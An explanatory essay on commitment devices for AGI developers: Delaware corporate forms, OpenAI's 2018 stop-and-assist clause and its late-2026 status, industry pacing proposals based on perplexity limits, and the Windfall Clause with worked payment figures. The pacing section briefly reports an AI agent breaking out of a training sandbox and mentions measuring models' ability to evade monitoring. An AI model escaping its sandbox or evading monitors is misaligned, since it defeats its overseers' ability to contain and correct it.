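# Corporate commitment devices for AGI developers: charters, windfall clauses, capped profit and benefit trusts

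## What a commitment device is, and the company law it relies on

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes a party for breaking a commitment or prevents it from doing so. Since the mid-2010s, companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) have adopted several such devices, and outsiders have urged them to adopt more. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of the devices are promises in a public document, while others are part of a company's legal structure, such as a cap on what investors may earn, a nonprofit that appoints the board, or a trust whose members have no financial stake in the business.

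All of these devices address the same problem, which is that a founder who sincerely means to put safety or the public first can't be sure the company will still do so years later, with rivals close behind, investors to repay and perhaps a fortune within reach. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three developers that profess to benefit humanity under different legal forms: Google, an ordinary for-profit company; OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and changed its form twice; and Anthropic, which pairs a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three end up resolving conflicts in favor of financial interest, largely because developing AI takes so much capital. On the figures Lévesque cites, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still ran an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Three companies are a small sample, and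 nobody can observe what each would have done under a plainer legal form, so the evidence that financial pressure exists is stronger than the evidence that legal form makes no difference to it.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of commitment. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so $16,000 really is the most they will pay. The buyer is better off because they gave up the option of paying more.

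Schelling was writing about bargaining, where the aim is to move somebody else. The same trick works on one's own later conduct, a use to which Schelling turned in later years, as he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, review the research on this second kind and offer the example of a runner who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training session. Let B be the benefit of running and C its cost, both as she judges them in the middle of the run. Without the contract she keeps running only if B is greater than C. With it, she keeps running if

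B + 1,000 > C.

So the contract works only if the penalty exceeds C − B, the size of the temptation. If the penalty is smaller, she walks anyway and loses the money too. Bryan and colleagues call a commitment "hard" when failure carries a real economic penalty and "soft" when the penalty is only psychological, and commitments can fall anywhere between the two.

A pledge by an AGI developer serves both ends. It constrains the company's later managers, and it gives rivals, employees and governments a reason to act differently today. The runner's inequality is harder to apply here, because she can guess in advance how strongly sore legs will tempt her, while the temptation facing an AGI company grows with the company's success. A financial or reputational penalty that looked severe in 2018 may therefore have to outweigh a gain that nobody could then measure.

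Schelling was equally interested in how commitments fail. The seller of the house can offer the third party a small sum to call off the bet. The third party has good reason to accept, because they would otherwise collect nothing. If everyone with a say can meet and renegotiate, the commitment is only as strong as the meeting is hard to arrange. Betting with many people is safer, because buying them all off costs more.

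Vague terms also weaken a commitment. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not set baseline amounts, so nobody could check afterwards whether a country had been rewarded or penalized. Schelling reports that the policy lacked credibility for this reason. He advised leaving little room for judgment and tying the commitment to visible acts, even if the line drawn is somewhat arbitrary.

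Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because few would lend to a borrower that no court could reach. As Schelling puts it, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A company that nobody can sue over a pledge risks only its reputation if it breaks the pledge. That risk can discourage a breach, but only where the public can see both the promise and the breach.

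A commitment device can bind too tightly. Halfway through the session, the runner may know more about how hard the run is than she did at the start, and Bryan and colleagues point out that the contract can then push her into the worse choice. A company that writes rules for AGI years before AGI exists may also learn things that make it regret those rules, which is a good reason to allow amendments. But the company could use the same amendment clause just because it wants more money.

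### Four questions and a golf course

How far a commitment device binds a company depends on what triggers it, what it then obliges the company to do, who can enforce it, and who can amend it. A restricted gift to a college, an example from outside AI, shows how much the last two matter.

In 1999 Robert Keeler signed a will that left Dartmouth College half the residue of his estate "for the sole purpose of upgrading and maintaining its golf course." He died in 2002, and $1.8 million went into a fund for the course. In July 2020 Dartmouth permanently closed the course. The New Hampshire Supreme Court described the resulting dispute in *In re Robert T. Keeler Maintenance Fund for the Hanover Country Club* (2023).

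The gift itself triggered the restriction, which covered all the money as soon as Dartmouth received it. The obligation applied only to the money, not to the land. Nothing in the bequest, as the court quotes it, required Dartmouth to keep a golf course.

Enforcing a charitable gift is usually the job of the state attorney general, who in New Hampshire acts through a director of charitable trusts. Keeler's estate tried to enter the case, together with the charitable foundation that his will had named to receive any money not needed for the course. They argued that the remaining money, which Valley News (2023) put at $3.8 million, should now go to the foundation. The court ruled that they had no standing, meaning no legal right to be heard on the matter, so it did not decide whether they were right. It gave two reasons for the rule. The people who benefit from a charity are a large and changing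 group, none of whom has a claim distinct from everyone else's, and if any of them could sue, the charity would waste its funds on litigation.

New Hampshire recognizes an exception that can let people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust sue. Judges weigh how extraordinary the disputed acts are, whether there was bad faith, whether the attorney general is available and effective, who the beneficiaries are, and whether letting the plaintiff sue is socially desirable. The court declined to extend that test to a donor's estate. It left open whether the estate could sue separately for breach of contract.

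The New Hampshire General Court's *Release or Modification of Restrictions on Management, Investment, or Purpose* allows a donor to agree to lift a restriction, but this donor had died. A court may also rewrite a restriction that has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, so long as the new use fits the charitable purposes in the original gift. The attorney general must have notice and a chance to object. Dartmouth applied to the probate court in August 2021 with the director's assent, and the court let it spend the money on practice areas and the college's golf programs instead.

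The restriction was strict on paper, but Dartmouth itself made it impracticable by deciding to close the course, and the attorney general's office, which alone had clear power to object, agreed to the change. The Supreme Court never decided whether the new use was proper. Delaware has adopted the same model law, in the Delaware Code's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act*, with the same two routes and a shortcut for small, old funds. If a fund holds less than $25,000 and is more than 20 years old, the institution may change an unworkable restriction itself, 60 days after telling the attorney general.

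### The legal forms

OpenAI and Anthropic are both organized under Delaware law, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Every corporation has a certificate of incorporation, the founding document that it files with the state and that sets out its purposes and its shares. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, part of a free online law textbook, compares the certificate to a constitution and notes that it is not a "forever" contract. To amend it, the board must propose a change and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. Founders can make the certificate harder to amend by writing in a higher voting threshold. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, only a vote of that same size can then remove the threshold. This works like the commitment in Schelling's house sale. A high threshold means a company must persuade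 more people, but it offers no protection if they all want the same change.

A share class is a category of shares with its own voting rights and its own claim, if any, on profits. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows almost any combination, including shares with a powerful vote and almost no right to money. The rights of a class may also depend on an outside event or another body's decision, provided the certificate of incorporation spells out how. An amendment that would harm one class's rights also needs that class's consent. These rules make share classes well suited to commitment devices. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside counsel Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains how Anthropic's trust uses a share class to elect directors.

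Directors and trustees also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for a given party or purpose. The main corporate forms differ largely in whom that duty serves and who may sue to enforce it.

In an ordinary for-profit corporation, the directors answer to the corporation and its stockholders. A stockholder who thinks they have failed can bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors. Open Casebook notes that there is no minimum holding, so a stockholder with a single share can sue if they meet the other procedural conditions.

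A nonprofit corporation has no owners to pay. It may earn money, but it must use that money to serve its purpose, and if that purpose is charitable, the directors owe their duty to it. Delaware's endowment law defines charitable purposes as the relief of poverty, education, religion, health, governmental purposes and any other purpose whose achievement benefits the community. This definition is broad enough to include developing AI safely. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders who could sue, the attorney general is its main supervisor, for the reasons the New Hampshire judges gave.

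Unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, a Delaware corporation without stock can amend that certificate by a majority vote of its governing body, and company law requires no outside approval. The main check on such a board is charity law, whose enforcement depends on how alert and persistent one public official is.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its certificate. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance three things: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. That reads like a strong obligation. The provisions on enforcement are much weaker:

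- The directors owe no duty, on account of the public benefit, to the people who are supposed to receive it. If a PBC promises to benefit humanity, no member of humanity can sue as a beneficiary.
- A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed and disinterested, and if it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."
- The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, unless its own certificate or bylaws require publication.
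- Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares may sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less than 2%.

The threshold is a serious obstacle at a company as large as an AI developer. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is roughly $2 billion of stock, and investors with that much at stake are less likely than most to complain that the directors care too much about profit. Listing the shares would cut the required stake to about $2 million. The rule also covers more types of lawsuit than it once did. In the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), it applied only to derivative suits, while the current text covers individual, derivative and "any other type of action." It has also become easier for a company to stop being a PBC. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*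 (2017) still had a section on special votes for certain amendments and mergers. The current subchapter has no such rule, so a PBC can drop its public purpose with a board resolution and the approval of a majority of the stock, unless its certificate requires more.

In practice, the PBC form lets directors put the public benefit ahead of profit, but very few people can make them do so. A company that wants a stronger commitment has to add a higher voting threshold, a special share class, a nonprofit parent, or a contract with someone who has standing to sue and is willing to do it.

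### Two worries, 2014 to 2018

Two fears led people to want such additions in AI. One was that a single company might end up with a large part of the world's wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this up in *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page credits the book as the origin of the idea that AI firms should promise to give away their extreme profits. Bostrom suggested that a firm distribute profits in the usual way up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it among all of humanity.

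Bostrom thought the promise would cost a firm almost nothing to make, since any given firm was very unlikely to reach the ceiling and managers and investors rarely plan around such remote outcomes. That is a good argument for asking early, but the whole cost would fall due when the firm had most reason to escape the commitment. Bostrom added that the guarantee was valuable only so far as people could trust it, and that a vague principle would eventually need specific, verifiable requirements. Researchers later developed the suggestion into the Windfall Clause, a promise to give away extreme profits. *FHI Report*, the post announcing their work, observed that most effort in their circle had gone into the risk of human extinction. It argued that a future in which advanced AI arrives safely but mainly benefits a small part of humanity would still fall far short of what was possible.

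The other fear was that developers would race to build AGI. A developer that spends six months on safety tests loses six months to its competitors, so each may skip precautions that all of them would prefer to take. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) traces a series of policy proposals to this danger and to the expectation that existing competition law alone would not restrain the firms. Sharing profits afterwards helps only indirectly, by making victory less lucrative. A more direct remedy is for a company to promise to leave the race under stated conditions. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to AGI first.

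## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit. The Charter is about a page long and groups OpenAI's promises under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. In the safety section, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project."

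The stop-and-assist clause commits OpenAI to stop competing and help the leading developer if OpenAI is losing, whereas most corporate pledges concern what a company will do if it succeeds. The clause is meant to give the leader more time for safety work. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of OpenAI and eighteen months ahead of everybody else. As long as OpenAI keeps competing, the leader can spend at most six months on extra safety work before it risks losing first place. If OpenAI drops out, the leader can spend eighteen. The benefit is smaller when other developers are close behind. If a third developer were only seven months behind the leader, OpenAI's withdrawal would give the leader only one extra month.

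### The terms OpenAI left open

Nearly every word that decides whether the clause applies is open to argument.

- **"Value-aligned."** The Charter has no definition. The phrase could refer to a project that shares OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity, or to one whose AI systems have acceptable goals.
- **"Safety-conscious."** OpenAI set no standard for this, such as a share of spending, a set of tests or an outside audit.
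- **"Close to building AGI before we do."** OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work" but does not say whether manual work counts, or how anyone would measure the result. "Before we do" also calls for a comparison between two companies that keep their best work secret.
- **"A better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."** This is the only number in the clause, and OpenAI offered it as what a typical trigger "might be." Nobody has the job of making the forecast.
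- **"Assisting."** Help could mean lending staff, handing over computing power or sharing safety research. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" that it would write when the time came.

The Charter names no one to decide whether the clause applies, so the decision falls to OpenAI's own management and board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, all but two of the nonprofit's 11 board members also sit on the board of the for-profit company. A finding that the clause applies would therefore come mostly from people who also oversee the business that would have to stop competing.

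Publishing the clause on a website does not by itself give rivals the right to sue over it, since OpenAI has not contracted with anyone to honor it. The Charter describes OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" as a duty to humanity, but courts are reluctant to let one member of so large a group sue, as the judges in the Dartmouth golf course case explained. The Charter also has no amendment procedure, so OpenAI can rewrite it whenever it likes, although people would probably remember the old version. ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy and lists it as a private company's document.

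Some of the vagueness is reasonable. In 2018 nobody knew what an AGI project would look like, and a precise rule could have forced OpenAI to help the wrong one. But OpenAI could have settled the procedure without knowing anything about the technology, for example by naming an outside panel to report each year on whether any rival met the conditions. Schelling advised tying a commitment to visible acts and leaving little room for judgment, and the clause does neither.

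OpenAI later described the promise in milder terms. In February 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause among the parts of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The post summarized the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them." Helping a rival with safety is a smaller commitment than helping it build AGI, and a reader of the summary could miss that OpenAI had promised to stop its own competing work.

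### Applying the trigger in late 2026

The suggested trigger is a forecast, so applying it means finding forecasts and working out what they imply for one particular rival.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028, less than fourteen months later. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for expecting advanced AI early. The Charter's two years would run to November 2028, so the chance over that period is at least as high.

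The milestone in these forecasts does not exactly match the Charter's definition. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than outperforming humans at most valuable work, which suggests that AGI in OpenAI's sense would come sooner. But if "economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing, a system that automates every office job might still fall short. If manual work is excluded, these forecasts imply that the chance of somebody building AGI by late 2028 is close to or above 50%.

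This is only one group's forecast, and it has changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most bullish member gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

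The clause, however, is about a particular project that gets there before OpenAI. Let P be the chance that anyone builds AGI within two years, and let s be the chance that a given rival is first if somebody does. The rival's chance of getting there first is P × s, which is better than even only if

s > 0.5 / P.

The rival needs a 77% share of the chances if P is 65%, and more than 62% if P is 80%. In a field with several strong developers, only a clear leader could have a share that large. On a looser reading, "success" means building AGI within two years, in any order. Several companies, including OpenAI, could then meet the condition at once, and whether the promise applied would depend on the words "before we do."

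Anthropic is the rival people usually have in mind, and the best outside evidence about its progress comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculate from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and they call the report the biggest reason they changed their minds.

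These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they can't show whether it is ahead of OpenAI. Most of the details that might help are secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." OpenAI is one of those developers, so Anthropic has good commercial reason to withhold information from the company that would have to judge whether Anthropic is about to win.

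### Whether the clause already applies

Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes an essay arguing that OpenAI should already have stepped aside for Anthropic. According to the essay, Anthropic is the kind of project the clause describes because it has a safety-focused culture and uses Constitutional AI, a method that trains models against a written set of principles. The essay also argues that yielding would prove OpenAI cares more about safety than about winning. The late-2026 forecasts strengthen the case for stepping aside because they suggest the clause's two-year condition could be met.

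OpenAI could answer that nobody has shown Anthropic to be ahead, and it could also dispute whether Anthropic is cautious enough to qualify. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading of it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. A company can pursue that plan carefully, but Anthropic is still an odd candidate for a clause meant to slow the final stretch of the race to AGI.

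Lifland and colleagues go further and write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make sure it pursues the goals its developers intend. If they are right, no developer is safe enough to deserve OpenAI's help. Giving the leader more staff and computing power might bring the danger sooner, unless the agreement required the leader to use its added lead time for precautions. The Charter contains no such condition. Lifland and colleagues instead recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

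OpenAI's withdrawal also would not slow Google or the several Chinese companies that build advanced models. In 2018 OpenAI could imagine a late race between two projects. When more contenders are close together, one company's exit gives the leader less extra time, for the reason given in the seven-month example above.

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI is already breaking its promise. The odds of AGI within two years look high enough on some serious forecasts, but the clause also requires a particular rival that is ahead of OpenAI and safe enough to help, and neither condition has been shown to hold. The clause would be almost as hard to apply if a rival really were about to build AGI first, because OpenAI could keep disputing the rival's lead, its safety record or the forecast until the rival had built it.

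### Antitrust law and concentrated power

OpenAI might find the promise hard to carry out lawfully, even if it wanted to. A company may decide on its own to leave a market, but OpenAI expected to carry out the clause through agreements. An agreement with a competitor to stop competing could violate Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the assistance took the form of a merger, regulators could also challenge it under the Clayton Act on the ground that it might substantially lessen competition.

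Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors justify a restraint by saying that competition itself is harmful. OpenAI makes the same kind of argument for its clause when it says that a race leaves too little time for precautions. A narrow agreement to share safety research would be easier to defend than one to shut down OpenAI's own AGI program. The narrow agreement would also fit the 2023 summary of the clause better than it would fit the original text.

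The other objection is that helping a rival could conflict with OpenAI's promise, also in the Charter, to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power." If one of the strongest developers stops competing and puts its resources behind the leader, one fewer independent AGI project remains and the leader's position improves. Whether that concentration is undue depends on who controls the leader and on what terms it accepts the help. The promise to assist specified neither, so OpenAI would have had to weigh one promise against the other.

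OpenAI's recent statements give this objection more weight than its Charter did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. In an earlier blog post quoted by Euronews (2026), Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was to share the technology broadly, "for no one to have the ring." The worry is fair, though it also suits a company with products to sell. Someone who holds it has a principled reason to keep competing even when a careful rival is ahead.

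### The merger approach of November 2023

OpenAI has never announced that the clause applied. It came closest to joining forces with a rival over a weekend in November 2023, just after its board dismissed Altman.

Reuters reported that month, citing people briefed on the matter, that the board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei declined both. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, testified about the proposal in October 2025 in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. He said the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether the director Helen Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He recalled a call with Anthropic's leaders, and said that he had opposed the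 idea while the other directors were more supportive. By his account, the talks ended soon afterwards because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

The episode is a weak test of the clause. The board had just removed its chief executive and needed somebody to run the company, which could by itself explain why it called a rival whose founders had once worked at OpenAI. Neither account describes the directors estimating anyone's chance of building AGI within two years or acting on the Charter.

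The events of November 2023 do show that OpenAI's directors would discuss combining with a competitor, at least in a crisis. They also show how little time there may be to arrange it. The Charter left the terms of any assistance for later, and two companies with different investors and structures had a few days to consider joining together. An agreement drafted before the crisis might have failed too, but the companies would have found the practical obstacles earlier.

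### The principles of April 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles that guide its work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not include the promise to stop competing and assist a rival, or mention the Charter.

The closest equivalent to this promise comes under resilience. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work." That leaves room for a pause. But it is an expectation rather than a commitment like the Charter's, and it does not require OpenAI to stop competing with anyone or help anyone else finish first.

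The new principles also focus more than the 2018 Charter on social and economic matters, such as who benefits from automation, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*. Altman's main fear in the post is that a handful of companies will control superintelligence, and he proposes putting capable AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he does not present competition among providers as the alternative. On that view, power can be widely spread even if most people get their AI from OpenAI, which suits OpenAI's interests. It is not obvious how a promise to let another developer take the lead would fit this approach.

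The evidence does not show that OpenAI repealed the clause. Altman's post does not withdraw it, and a copy of OpenAI's Charter page stored on June 24, 2026, two months after the new principles appeared, still contains it in full. Much of the press nevertheless took the omission as a repeal. Euronews, for instance, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded competitor.

OpenAI did not reaffirm the promise either. In a policy agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the "five core principles," with a link to Altman's post. The company then had two statements of principle online, and the one it named as its guide did not contain the promise. Altman had also committed to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change," but OpenAI had not explained what had become of the clause.

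It is unclear whether any document besides the Charter contains the promise. The promise would be much stronger in a certificate of incorporation, which stockholders must vote to amend, or in an agreement with a state attorney general, who could hold OpenAI to it. OpenAI does have an agreement with California's attorney general, the 2025 memorandum of understanding over its restructuring. The requirement that *OpenAI Report Card* examines most closely, an extra director who serves only the nonprofit, affects who would decide whether to help a rival but does not oblige them to help. When OpenAI cited the clause in 2023 as part of its structure, it named only the Charter. On this evidence, the clause is best treated as a public promise that was still published in mid-2026 and is backed only by OpenAI's reputation.

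### Limits that depend on rivals

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began to argue for slowing, or "pacing," AI development, but only if other companies did the same. The Charter, by contrast, committed OpenAI to stop competing whether or not other companies promised anything in return.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a specific proposal in late November. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported, it used perplexity as a shared yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

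perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. The expression inside the brackets is the model's loss, so a limit on perplexity also limits loss. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to reach a stated milestone.

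A week later Altman and Brockman gave the idea OpenAI's backing. They proposed that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

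Their case for shared rules is that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI had some experience of this in September, when it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost." So OpenAI can stop on its own for a while when it sees an immediate danger. The Charter requires a much greater sacrifice, an open-ended stop when a rival is about to win.

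People can at least calculate perplexity, unlike the terms of the 2018 clause. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a company could still cheat. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite however capable it was. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up quickly once the limit loosened or somebody broke it.

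Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because they think a flawed standard would still slow development and companies could improve it over time. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and they note that Pachocki did not name one. The stop-and-assist clause also doesn't name a third party to judge compliance.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. It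 does not capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practices tasks and receives rewards. On Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and its o1 scores 142.5, although their losses are nearly the same. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

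Kaplan also argued that companies could easily make their loss look worse, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which carries a greater risk of AI departing from human intentions. The suggested remedy is to also track a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions are sensible, but each is one more thing the companies must agree on before any of them has to slow down.

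Anthropic has attached the same condition to its own restraint. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* noted Amodei's call for coordinated pacing and announced a plan to embed independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Mowshowitz finds the same division in the prospectus, which is written for investors who would want to know if the company intended to fall behind. On his reading, Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

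When developers promise restraint only if their rivals do the same, they lose the main reason to break the promise, since nobody gains ground while everyone holds back. But a single holdout can release all the others. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October that Altman had described to employees three proposals under discussion in the industry, and it stressed how hard it would be to get every leading developer to agree. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic were still debating what to measure. The evaluators are the only part of these plans that Anthropic has committed to regardless of what its rivals do, and they can observe and report but cannot make the company stop.

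## The Windfall Clause: a promise to give away extreme profits

A company that signs a Windfall Clause promises to give away part of its profits if AI ever makes them very large relative to the world economy. The clause would bind the winner of the race to AGI, whereas OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would bind a company that is losing it. Bostrom suggested such a promise in 2014, but his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did little with the idea for several years because they weren't sure company directors could lawfully sign one. Cullen O'Keefe, who arrived there as an intern in the summer of 2018, looked into the law and concluded that they could, as O'Keefe recounts in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020).

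*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short conference paper, set out the proposal. A full report of the same name (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) worked out the details. In the report, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that they were not very confident anybody ought to adopt the clause and mainly wanted to start a discussion. OpenAI helped to fund the work, and O'Keefe had joined the company by the time the report came out.

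### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as annual pre-tax profit of at least about 1% of gross world product, the combined output of every country in a year. They chose a relative measure because a dollar threshold goes out of date. A profit that looks extreme today could be ordinary in 2060, especially if AI makes the world economy grow much faster. They also worry about one company's share of the world's income, which a dollar figure doesn't measure.

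The windfall function is the schedule that sets what share of profit the company owes at each level of profit. The report offers one as an illustration. If W is gross world product and P is the company's profit for the year, the company owes:

| Annual profit P | Amount owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of W | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% of W | 0.01 × (P − 0.001W) |
| 1% to 10% of W | 0.00009W + 0.20 × (P − 0.01W) |
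| Above 10% of W | 0.01809W + 0.50 × (P − 0.1W) |

The rates of 1%, 20% and 50% are marginal, as in an income tax. Each applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company never ends up poorer by earning more. The constants at the start of the last two lines are what the company owes on the lower brackets.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would start to owe money when its annual profit passed $120 billion, and the 20% rate would begin at $1.2 trillion. Assuming the world's most profitable company made about $200 billion before tax in its latest year, it would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the threshold. That is $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit. An error of $50 billion in the profit estimate would change the amount owed by only $500 million.

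A company with profits equal to 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. The total of $250.8 billion, about 10.5% of its profit, would be by far the largest corporate gift in history, but shared equally among eight billion people it comes to about $31 each per year. Even a company earning a tenth of world output would owe only about $270 per person. These sums could pay for a great deal of malaria prevention, but they couldn't replace wages lost to AI, one of the problems the clause is meant to ease.

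No company on record had reached the 20% bracket when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. Only Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1% of world output, while Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06%. The 1% bracket roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is included partly because a company that has made small payments for years can't easily claim later that it never meant the promise to bind.

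### Why the promise is cheap before anyone has won

Promising to share trillions in profits costs a company little if it will probably never earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated this cost for a hypothetical company that, in 2019, had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, and they assumed these payments would continue forever. They discounted the payments at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, which gave an expected present cost of $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year.

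Their discounting is slightly off. They multiplied by 0.9 for each year of delay, while the standard method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.08 billion. A large company could still afford that, but only because the profits look unlikely and distant. If the company instead had a 20% chance of reaching the same profits in five years, the expected cost by the standard method would be about $670 billion, some 600 times as much.

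O'Keefe and colleagues understood this and called the project time-sensitive. The late-2026 forecasts of AGI within a couple of years suggest that the period when the promise costs little may be ending for the leading developers. The promise may still cost little, though, because AGI might not bring any company a windfall. If several companies sell similar systems, competition could pass most of the gains to customers.

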